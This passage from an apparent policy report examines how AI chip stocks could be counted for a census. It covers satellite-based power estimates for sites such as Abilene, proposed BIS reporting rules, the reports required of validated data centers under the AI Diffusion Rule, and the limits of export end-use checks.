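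The method relies on heat. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate the capacity of each unit from manufacturers' specifications, and then calculate:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

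One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, and Epoch's model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to almost exactly the same capacity. At the sites where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model partly on those sites, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook the equipment at Fairwater for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

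Some chips are hard to detect from above. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch also warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Surveys differ even on the largest sites. Data Center Richness notes in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, whereas the research company SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

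Identifying the chips is also difficult. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 megawatts, assuming Google has installed four types of TPU there. With Abilene's computing power per megawatt, the site would have 293,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting the chips at Abilene

Abilene is probably the large US site where chips are easiest to count, because so many records describe it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* draws on an air permit application, a Texas building filing, satellite and drone images, and statements by Crusoe and Oracle.

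The site has eight nearly identical buildings. On a September 2026 earnings call, Oracle said it had delivered six of them, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. That is 103 megawatts each, matching a figure that Crusoe had reported earlier. The chips are mainly Nvidia's B200, in a version that draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, so each building can hold:

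103,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

This is close to Epoch's figure of 50,000 chips for the first building. Eight such buildings would hold about 400,000 chips, or roughly a million H100-equivalents.

heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives twice as many, at 800,000. The likely reason is Nvidia's naming. A "GB200" is strictly a board with two B200 chips, but companies often use the name for a single chip. The power figures settle the question, because 800,000 chips would need about 1,670 megawatts for computing alone and the plan for the whole site was 1,200.

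The other uncertainties are smaller. Epoch found six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and used 147. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch inferred from the pace of construction that they were running by November 1. It also thinks some of the chips are B300s, which draw up to 1.4 kilowatts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

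| Assumption | Chips |
|---|---|
| Epoch's main figures | 400,000 |
| 139 megawatts per building | 378,000 |
| 190 megawatts per building | 517,000 |
| Last two buildings still empty | 300,000 |
| B300s in every building | 338,000 |

Epoch's analysis suggests that its estimates of computing power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that margin gives a range of about 290,000 to 560,000 chips, which includes every figure in the table.

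This estimate is precise enough to rank the country's largest sites but far too imprecise to check an inventory. If the owner declared 290,000 chips and had 400,000, the declaration would still be within the range, and the 110,000 undeclared chips could carry out more than twenty 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

While a site is growing, the date of an estimate matters as much as the method. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts Abilene at 500,000 H100-equivalents in one version and 250,000 in another. The higher figure includes two buildings that looked finished from above in March 2026 but probably did not start running until May.

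### Attempts to make owners report

The US government came close to requiring some of this information. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its location and total computing power. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models.

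BIS then proposed a standing reporting requirement in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and of any new cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with links faster than 300 gigabits a second. They would also have had to disclose their plans for the next six months and answer BIS's questions within 30 days. The rule would have covered anyone in the United States and any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches, so a Chinese company's Texas subsidiary would have had to report.

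The proposal had two weaknesses as the basis for a census. One was its size limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,500 H100s running at their 8-bit speed. A cluster slightly below the limit could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the limits in 2024. Abilene alone now has about twenty times the computing power of the smallest reportable cluster.

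The reports also might not have included chip models or quantities. BIS could have asked for them, but the rule only required its questions to address other topics, such as training plans, security and safety tests.

President Trump withdrew the executive order soon after taking office in January 2025, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. BIS does not appear to have taken its proposed reporting rule any further. A tracker of federal rules still lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) only as a proposal, with comments closed on October 11, 2024. BIS may still have the answers to the January 2024 survey, but they predate about 97 percent of today's computing power.

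No federal or state measure from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the proposal with a requirement to report chips or clusters. The closest is a bill in Congress that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes it as a mandatory version of a voluntary scheme proposed in 2024. If the bill passed, the reports would provide an official list of large sites but would not have to include their chips. At Abilene's density, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 43,000 H100-equivalents without having to report.

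BIS might not need a new law to collect chip counts. It based both the 2024 survey and the proposed rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and inspect a company's records, "premises or property", so on its face it could support physical checks as well as surveys. BIS has used it to question companies that design, make or distribute semiconductors, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing and related methods, Newsroom America reports. There is no sign that BIS has used section 705 to count AI chips since January 2024.

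The power may also lapse soon. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Defense Production Act's authorities. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gave December. A government planning a census would want Congress to renew section 705 first or write a separate reporting duty into law.

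### Objections to a domestic register

Reporting to a register would take companies time, but the expense would probably be small compared with what they spend on chips. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all respondents combined 5,000 hours a year. A register with a lower size threshold would cover many more owners. If 5,000 owners each spent 40 hours a quarter at $100 an hour, the total would be $80 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the cost of servers and networks for one gigawatt of data center capacity. Small owners would bear the heaviest burden for their size and would need a shorter form, since a university with three eight-chip servers would otherwise spend the same 160 hours a year as Oracle.

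In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. The objection is stronger against a requirement to report models than against a chip register, because the number of operations used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, while a chip register is meant to measure computing power itself.

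Companies also regard chip counts as trade secrets, because a rival could use them to work out how large a model a company can train and when. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the information was "extremely sensitive". Section 705 already bars the government from disclosing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This rule should protect companies reasonably well from competitors. It would also keep the numbers from Chinese inspectors during a halt, unless the president made that determination.

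The most serious objection to a register is that it would give spies and saboteurs a list of targets. The usual reply is that such lists already exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes satellite views of the largest sites and that SemiAnalysis sells its own survey to companies. A foreign military can also buy the same satellite images.

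This reply works for Abilene, which nobody could hide, but less well for a site with 2,000 chips in an ordinary office park, which is protected partly because few people know it is there. The government could reduce the risk by storing addresses separately from chip counts, so that a thief would need to steal both files. It could also collect the addresses of small sites only once a halt began, but owners would then have time to move their chips before anyone recorded where they were.

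## Inventory reports from validated data centers

In October 2024, BIS created the data center validated end-user (VEU) authorization, which would let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each order. These data centers would have to report their AI chips to the US government every six months. BIS added a more detailed chip count in January 2025. The reports would come closer to a census than anything else in US export rules, but there is no public sign that any data center ever filed one.

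### How a data center qualified

BIS already had a VEU program for companies in China and India. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), its members included the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the data center version was harder to join. A data center could qualify if it was in a country where AI chips needed a license, other than a D:5 country. In 2024, the eligible countries included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not France, Japan or Malaysia, where most buyers didn't need a license.

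Either the operator or a supplier could apply. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), applicants were to list current and potential customers, disclose any business with companies on US sanctions lists, describe the site's security and network, and state how much computing power each intended use would require. An operator that described enough work for 5,000 chips but wanted to buy 20,000 would have had to explain the difference. The operator's government had to assure the United States that the chips would be used safely.

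Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then decided together whether to approve the applicant, and could ask to visit the site first. Under CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, they must vote unanimously to approve an applicant, but need only a majority to remove one later. BIS would send a successful applicant a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions.

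One approval could replace many licenses because BIS had already examined the recipient. A site that bought from three suppliers every month would otherwise keep needing new licenses, each taking about two months at BIS's 2025 average. BIS would no longer have a license file for each order, but it would get regular reports from the site. Those reports would be more useful for a census, since a license only shows what BIS allowed.

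### The reports due in January and July

BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists what an operator had to report:

- the current inventory of eligible items it had received;
- when the items arrived and who received them;
- how it was using its computing power;
- its current customers and what each was using.

The last two items could help inspectors detect a banned training job on declared chips. If the operator of a site with 15,000 H100s reported that one customer was using 14,000 of them, an inspector would know to ask about that customer first.

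However, the wording allows weak reports. Operators had to include this information "as appropriate", so the details could differ between approval letters. "Eligible items" covers any controlled equipment a data center needs, so an inventory might mix servers with network switches without listing how many chips each server held. It might also leave out chips that the site had bought earlier under ordinary licenses. BIS gave a postal address for the reports but no standard form, so someone building a database might have to enter the figures by hand.

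The reports were due by July 15 for the first half of the year and January 15 for the second. The June 30 figures would be 199 days old when the next report was due.

Companies that reexported chips to an approved site also had to report every six months, giving the site's name and address, the quantity, the value and the ECCN. This would have covered servers flown directly from Taiwan to Riyadh, which don't appear in US customs filings. If the supplier reported 1,250 servers and the operator listed 1,200, BIS would have known to look for the other 50. Suppliers had to tell the operator in writing what each shipment contained, and both had to keep the notice.

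### On-site reviews and limits on moving chips

Operators had to let US officials review their records, including on site. The reviews covered the inventory reports, so an official could have compared the latest report with the servers at the data center. BIS said only that reviews would be "periodic", so a site might have gone years without one.

An operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations. If it had approved sites in Riyadh and Jeddah, it could truck servers between them but not sell them to the company next door. It needed specific permission from BIS to send them to another country. If the operator obeyed these rules, an address in the files would stay correct longer than the address on an ordinary license.

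Inventory reports could stop while the chips were still in use. If chips no longer needed a license for the site's country, the operator would no longer be bound by the conditions on chips it already had, although BIS could still review the old records. BIS can also withdraw an approval, as it did for some companies in China with its 2025 rule *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations*. A data center that lost its status would keep its chips but might no longer have to report them.

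### The chip accounting added in January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule split the data center program into two types. Universal status let operators headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country build in many countries under one approval. National status covered a single country and depended on an agreement between its government and the United States.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out the new reporting terms. Every February 1 and August 1, an operator would have to submit a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for itself, its parent companies and its subsidiaries. This would include the types and quantities of chips it had bought, transferred and installed, and chips it had received but not yet installed. It would also have to account for any "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" of chips.

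Suppose that the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example had national status and filed an accounting for its site in Johor. The entry for H200s might look like this:

| Line | H200s |
|---|---|
| Stock in the February report | 10,000 |
| Received since then | +2,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | −64 |
| Moved to the company's other approved site | −1,000 |
| Resold with BIS's permission | −240 |
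| **Expected on August 1** | **10,696** |
| Installed | 9,896 |
| In storage | 792 |
| **Declared on August 1** | **10,688** |

The difference is eight chips, or one server. It could be a clerical error or a theft, but either way BIS would know which site to ask and roughly when the discrepancy arose. Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation, which includes the failed and stored chips that sales data can't identify.

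The reports would probably also have covered chips inside the United States. US companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the country, measured on the reporting dates, and BIS could not have checked this without their domestic totals. If Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had all obtained universal status, their five reports would have covered about 39 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

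### What the accounting would have missed

The requirement to count installed chips has a gap in its wording. It applies to data centers in all destinations "except" Macau, D:5 countries and countries that are not on the list of allies. Read literally, this excludes Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, so a company such as the Johor operator could have cited the text to leave out the line for installed chips. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, because diversion was a greater concern in those countries than in the allied ones, and the rule's next paragraph includes them in the operator's total computing power.

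The accounting also did not require serial numbers. An operator expecting a visit in Johor could bring in 125 servers from its other site, and an official who counted 1,336 servers could not tell that some belonged elsewhere. The operator would probably have had the serial numbers, because the supplement required it to inventory each delivery and maintain a chain of custody during transport. BIS could therefore have required them in the report without adding much work.

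An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centers met federal security standards, but no independent party had to check the chip counts. Having the assessor also open a random sample of servers seems like an easy improvement, since it would already be checking the sites' security.

The counts were also six months apart, and the 181 days from February 1 to August 1 would be enough for two consecutive 90-day training runs. MIRI's draft treaty calls for updates at least every 90 days. The supplement was stricter about movements between countries. It required an operator with universal status to give BIS 60 days' notice, while the MIRI draft would require 14.

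The largest omission is every operator that never sought approval. A French company with data centers only in France, or an American company with data centers only in the United States, could buy chips without VEU status and so would have had no reason to take on the reporting requirement. For a complete count, every chip owner would have to report, including those not seeking permission to buy more.

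### Ten expected applications

BIS expected the October 2024 rule to produce ten applications. The forecast is weak because it comes from a standard paragraph on paperwork that allows 29.4 minutes per application, which is probably not enough time to write a cybersecurity plan. Still, it suggests that BIS was planning for a small group of large operators.

If each of the ten had one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, their reports would cover 100,000, or 1 percent of the roughly 10 million now outside the United States and China. If each site instead had 100 megawatts of computing equipment, with as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the Abilene data center, the reports would cover about 864,000. That is 9 percent of the stock outside the United States and China, and less than 2 percent of the world's stock. The shares might be higher, because one application could include several data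 centers.

A program of ten operators filing twice a year would produce twenty reports a year, few enough for BIS to read each one and follow up on discrepancies. It could also test the forms and inspections that a larger register would need.

It is unclear whether BIS has approved any data centers. BIS lists approved companies in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, and since October 2024 the list has had a column showing whether each approval is "General" or "Data Center". The entries at the top of the October 2024 list are all general approvals for chip companies in China, as expected, since the same rule created the data center type. BIS does not appear to have announced a data center approval since then. A census could start by searching the latest version of the list before looking for inventory reports.

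BIS is unlikely to have approved many data centers, because applicants had only about three months to obtain their government's assurances and a unanimous vote before BIS changed the terms in January 2025. Companies did not have to comply with the new terms until May 15, 2025, according to the Federal Register, and BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce them. The first chip accounting would have been due that August. A site approved before the end of 2024 could have owed one of the simpler reports as early as January 15, 2025. If such a report exists, it is probably in BIS's files, but anyone compiling a census should assume that this source has no chip counts until BIS produces a report.

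### The program after November 2026

Supplement No. 10 was still in the regulations in August 2026. The November 2026 rule amended the part of the EAR that contains the VEU program, but neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions the program by name.

Gayed (2026) writes in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS removed the data center framework from the regulations. Elsewhere he writes that BIS removed the program's caps, which would be a narrower change. The chip accounting is almost certainly gone either way, because it was part of the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. It is less clear whether the October 2024 version of the program is also gone, because BIS created it separately, before the AI Diffusion Rule, and could have gone back to it when it removed the later changes.

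If the October 2024 version survived, it would now be open to more data centers than when BIS wrote it, because sites in Malaysia and the four other countries newly covered by the license requirement would qualify. The Johor operator could apply, and would have good reason to if it planned to buy chips every few months. US-headquartered operators in those countries would have little reason to apply, because they are exempt from the new requirement as long as their suppliers report the sales.

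Those supplier reports are monthly, and the first were due on December 1, 2026, according to Gayed. They would reach BIS much sooner than the VEU reports, but they cover sales and don't show what is still at the site.

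## The AI Diffusion Rule as a worldwide count

The chip accounting for validated data centers was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule also required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, and it limited how much computing power most countries could receive. To apply those limits, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country. BIS never enforced the rule, but the rule's terms are detailed enough to work out which chips the totals would have included.

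### Three groups of countries

The rule's full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), made a license the default everywhere. One reason was to give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The rule then treated three groups of countries differently, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls tiers:

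| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (allies) | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, plus the United States itself | No license for companies headquartered in the group, if they signed a certification |
| Tier 2 (capped) | All other countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia and Poland | Approval presumed until the country reached its limit, then denial |
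| Tier 3 | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | Denial presumed |

Whether a buyer needed a license depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data center was. A French company could have gotten chips for a data center in Paris without a license, but an Indian company with a data center also in Paris would have needed one. BIS would have presumed approval for the Indian company because its site was in France. It was unclear from the rule's text whether those chips would count toward India's limit.

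### Charging an order to a country's total

The rule allotted each capped country a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That is about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 22,000 of the more powerful B200s. BIS could double the allocation for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

BIS meant the allocation to support any AI model "short of the frontier". But under the optimistic assumptions used earlier, one operator with 49,900 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. The rule treated unpublished models trained with at least that many operations as sensitive and required a license to export their weights (the numbers that training produces).

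A seller would have applied for a separate license for each country. BIS would have added the TPP of each approved order to that country's total, and it planned to publish the totals online. Once a country reached its allocation, BIS would have denied further applications.

The totals would therefore have measured approvals rather than deliveries. BIS reduced this problem by making these licenses valid for one year instead of the usual four, so a seller couldn't hold unused permission for long. But the rule did not specify whether BIS would subtract the TPP of a license that expired unused from the totals.

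BIS also described the allocation as a limit on each country's "installed base", and said that lost, broken, relocated or resold chips would stop counting. BIS could have subtracted those chips only if it learned about them. Validated operators had to report such changes, but the rule created no similar requirement for ordinary licensees. Unless BIS added one to each license, the totals would mostly have gone up.

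Resale, for example, could cause double counting. Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur sold 2,000 of its H200s to another Malaysian company. The sale would need its own license, so BIS would add 31,664,000 TPP to Malaysia's total for the new owner. If BIS didn't subtract the same amount for the old owner, it would count those chips twice.

### Small orders and factories

A buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and without a parent there, could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. This license exception, called Low Processing Performance, allowed about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group couldn't multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception had several other conditions:

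- The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without using a distributor.
- The buyer had to certify that it had not already received its limit for the calendar year from all sellers combined.
- The seller had to send BIS that certification within 30 days of shipping, and notify BIS in advance of any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.
- The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

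BIS would have learned something about small orders from these notices, but the standard certification had no space for the number of chips. A company that bought 100 H100s might therefore have given BIS only its name and a general description of the goods.

BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward each country's total, which would have left out small orders because they needed no license. If ten companies in one country had each bought the license-free maximum for three years, they would have received 807,000,000 TPP. That is more than the country's whole allocation, but its official total would have stayed at zero.

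Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered chips that a private company was developing, producing or storing before delivery to the final user. These chips also didn't count toward the totals. Otherwise, a country with a large server factory could have used up its allocation on servers bound for other countries.

### Three orders to Malaysia

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and three buyers in Malaysia had ordered H200s in 2026. The cloud company in Kuala Lumpur buys its 10,000 chips under a license, a Malaysian bank buys 1,600 under the exception for small orders, and a validated operator in Johor buys 30,000.

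| Buyer | H200s | TPP | Added to Malaysia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (license) | 10,000 | 158,320,000 | 158,320,000 |
| Bank (small-order exception) | 1,600 | 25,331,200 | 0 |
| Validated operator | 30,000 | 474,960,000 | 0 |
| **All three** | **41,600** | **658,611,200** | **158,320,000** |

Malaysia would appear to have used 20 percent of its allocation, but its published total would include only 24 percent of the chips. BIS could have found the rest by adding the chips reported in the advance notice of the bank's order and in the inventory reports from Johor.

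A validated operator's chips did not count toward a country's ordinary allocation because each operator had its own allocation in each country. Under the rule, the operator's allocation rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. A single operator could eventually have had more than six times Malaysia's ordinary allocation, and several operators could have built in the same country. BIS intended the difference to encourage buyers to accept its security conditions. It set the operators' allocations about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

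### Limits on where large companies could build

The rule set no fixed limit in TPP for operators with universal validated status, but it restricted where they could put their AI computing power. An operator could have no more than 25 percent of it outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A US operator also had to keep at least half in the United States.

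For a US company with 4 million H100-equivalents, these limits would have been:

- 2 million outside the United States;
- 1 million outside the United States and the allied countries;
- 280,000 in Malaysia, or in any other single capped country.

To work out these numbers, the company would have had to count all its chips. It would have had a reason not to miss any, because overlooking 1 million of its American chips would have lowered its apparent limit for Malaysia to 210,000.

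Because the limit for each country was a percentage of a company's total chips, a company could have raised it by overstating that total. A company that claimed to own 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 4 million could have put 350,000 in Malaysia instead of 280,000. BIS's auditors would have needed to look for declared chips that did not exist. During a halt, owners would more likely be tempted to leave out real chips, so auditors would need different checks.

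### What the totals would have missed

Even perfectly accurate country totals would have covered only a small part of the world's stock of AI chips, because they left out the United States, which has about 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022.

Sales to allied companies would have left little evidence. Each buyer signed one certification promising not to pass the chips on to prohibited users. The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253,000,000 TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s. A French company with 13,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, could have stayed below that level.

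Chips that were already abroad did not count either, because the totals started in 2025. At the end of 2024, the world had about 6 million H100-equivalents. If 18 percent of them were outside the United States and China, as in Epoch's figures for all deliveries since 2022, the totals would have omitted about 1.1 million, some of them in allied countries. BIS also said exports would count from January 13, but companies did not have to comply with the new license requirement until May 15, so a sale to Malaysia in March would normally have produced no license to add to the totals.

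Chips resold illegally would have stayed in the wrong country's total, because neither the buyer nor the seller would have applied for a license. The totals would also have omitted chips outside US jurisdiction and those that Chinese companies made and used in China. High-end gaming cards would have been missing too, because a separate exception let sellers ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers to most of the world without a license, even if their TPP was above the usual threshold.

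### Objections from industry and allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS in April to rethink the rule. Some of its objections were about the accuracy of the totals. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, either to secure part of a country's allocation or to block competitors. A single large cloud company could have used up a country's whole allocation.

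BIS's purchase-order requirement would have made such applications harder, and the one-year licenses would have made them less useful. But a purchase order could be conditional on approval, so a company might have placed an inflated order at little risk. The totals would probably have overstated demand in countries close to their limits.

The association also warned that BIS would count the same silicon several times during manufacturing. In its example, chips with a real capacity of 900,000 TPP add 2,700,000 TPP to the totals of the countries they pass through. A separate January 2025 rule caused the problem by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that many advanced wafers were for AI chips.

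The manufacturing exception should have prevented most of this double counting. But Perkins Coie explains that, for certain chips, the separate rule limited the exception to designers that BIS had approved or that met other criteria. The objection was therefore strongest for wafers from other designers. Foundries could not rely on those designers' specifications, so they might not have known what TPP to declare.

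Other objections were about the limits themselves. India and Luxembourg had the same allocation, although India has more than a thousand times as many people. BIS could reply that India could host several validated operators, each with its own larger allocation, but this required Indian companies to pass a demanding review and their government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

The association also thought the small-order limit would soon be out of date, because the TPP of some members' products had almost quadrupled in two years. The limit of about 1,700 H100s equaled only 750 B200s.

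Allied governments objected too, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 in the capped group. BIS said it had chosen the favored countries for their measures against diversion and for how their companies were likely to use AI, but it did not explain why Poland or Portugal did not meet these criteria.

BIS defended worldwide licensing mainly by arguing that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. It also argued that the exceptions would spare most ordinary trade. The association disagreed and warned that the limits would push customers toward suppliers such as Huawei. That shift would have made the count less complete as well as reducing US sales, because a data center that switched to Chinese chips might disappear from US records.

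The strongest objections were to the caps, which a worldwide count doesn't need. BIS could have required sellers to report every foreign sale without limiting how many chips a country could buy. Companies would still have complained about paperwork, but they would have had less reason to inflate their orders, and allied governments less reason to protest.

### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported that BIS also promised a replacement. According to another law firm, O'Melveny, sellers could keep supplying countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel without the additional license reviews.

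On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to issue a replacement for the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's list of approved buyers to be the template for other partner countries. Such a list does not require BIS to keep national totals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, ending the worldwide license requirement. It also removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

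The manufacturing exception may be the most useful surviving part of the rule for a census. BIS's 2025 version required companies using the exception to track how many controlled chips entered and left each facility, and to update the records at least every six months. If BIS kept those terms, some suppliers should have counts of chips in factories and warehouses, which surveys of working data centers miss. But the companies keep these records themselves, and they need the exception only where a shipment would otherwise require a license. So a supplier to a warehouse in Malaysia might have to keep a count, but a supplier to a server factory in Taiwan probably would not.

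## End-use checks and diverted chips

A license or customs filing can list a chip as being in Johor when it is in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds such errors mainly through end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer either before BIS decides on a license (a pre-license check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks, or about one for every 565 license applications, and the rest were post-shipment verifications.

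These figures cover every kind of controlled export. BIS did not break them down by product or result, so they don't show how many visits were to buyers of AI chips.

### From selection to visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) gives the fullest public account of the end-use check process. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers and proposes a check. If a supervisor approves it, the specialist asks the exporter for the license, invoice and shipping papers. The specialist also notifies the foreign government, the buyer or both. The officials who will make the visit arrange a date through the US embassy.

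Officers posted abroad carry out about 88 percent of checks. "Sentinel" teams, pairs of agents who travel from the United States, do most of the rest. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a Sentinel team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six checks a day, a team may have enough time to find a crate of electronics but not to inspect a large data center.

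The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers abroad, so an end-use visit depends on the cooperation of the host government and the buyer. The November 2026 rule may give BIS some leverage, because the bureau warned that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls.

### What an officer can see in a server hall

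The officer's job is to confirm that the buyer is genuine, received the goods, and hasn't sent them elsewhere. Suppose an officer goes to Johor to check the 10,000 H200s in the earlier example. The invoice lists 1,250 servers, and the officer finds rows of cabinets full of closed machines. The officer can count the machines and, if the exporter has provided serial numbers, check some of those numbers against the labels on the machines.

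Confirming that the chips are inside the servers is harder. The operator would have to shut one down and open it, which it won't want to do often if customers are using the machines. It could instead run software that lists the chips in each server, but the officer would then rely on what the operator chose to display.

A check also covers only one transaction, whereas the on-site reviews planned for validated data centers would have covered a site's whole inventory. If the hall in Johor held another 3,000 servers from earlier orders, the officer could complete the check without recording them.

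### Ratings and their consequences

BIS gives each check one of three ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The officer found the goods in proper use | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion or another violation | BIS puts the parties on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | BIS puts the parties on the watch list and may add them to the public Unverified List |

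The watch list flags a company's future license applications for closer review. An unfavorable check can also lead BIS to add the buyer to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, and to send agents to question the exporter. None of these steps locates the missing goods. After an unfavorable or unverified result, a chip census would usually have to remove an address without having a new one to replace it.

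BIS told the Senate subcommittee in 2024 that, on average, about a quarter of checks are rated unfavorable or unverified. That share is not a diversion rate, because an unverified buyer may only have refused to let the officer in.

### The inspector general's audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined how BIS used end-use checks to enforce its controls on Russia and Belarus, not its controls on AI chips. BIS made 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and its case system listed 676 of them as mainly about those two countries. Officers rated 544 of these favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed all the unfavorable and unverified checks and 25 of the favorable ones, 157 in total.

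In 111 of the 157 cases, the system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. When the auditors asked, specialists supplied more documents for 79 of them, but for seven checks they could not find any documents, not even the officer's report of the visit. Because the auditors deliberately chose mostly unsuccessful checks, the 71 percent rate of missing evidence may not be typical of all checks.

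BIS also followed up inconsistently. It had not opened a lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. It had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. In another case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient was supposed to be. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

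The percentages may not apply to AI chips, but the record-keeping weaknesses probably do, because BIS uses the same system for other checks. Senate staff who examined the system in 2024 found that it could not search the text inside documents or accept Excel files. Anyone using it for a census would have to open the files one at a time to find the address and server count from each data center visit.

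Even the number of checks on a given subject is uncertain. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion over the same two years, almost twice the auditors' 676. The auditors' count is probably lower because it includes only checks that were mainly about Russia or Belarus.

### Officers, budgets and the dispute over numbers

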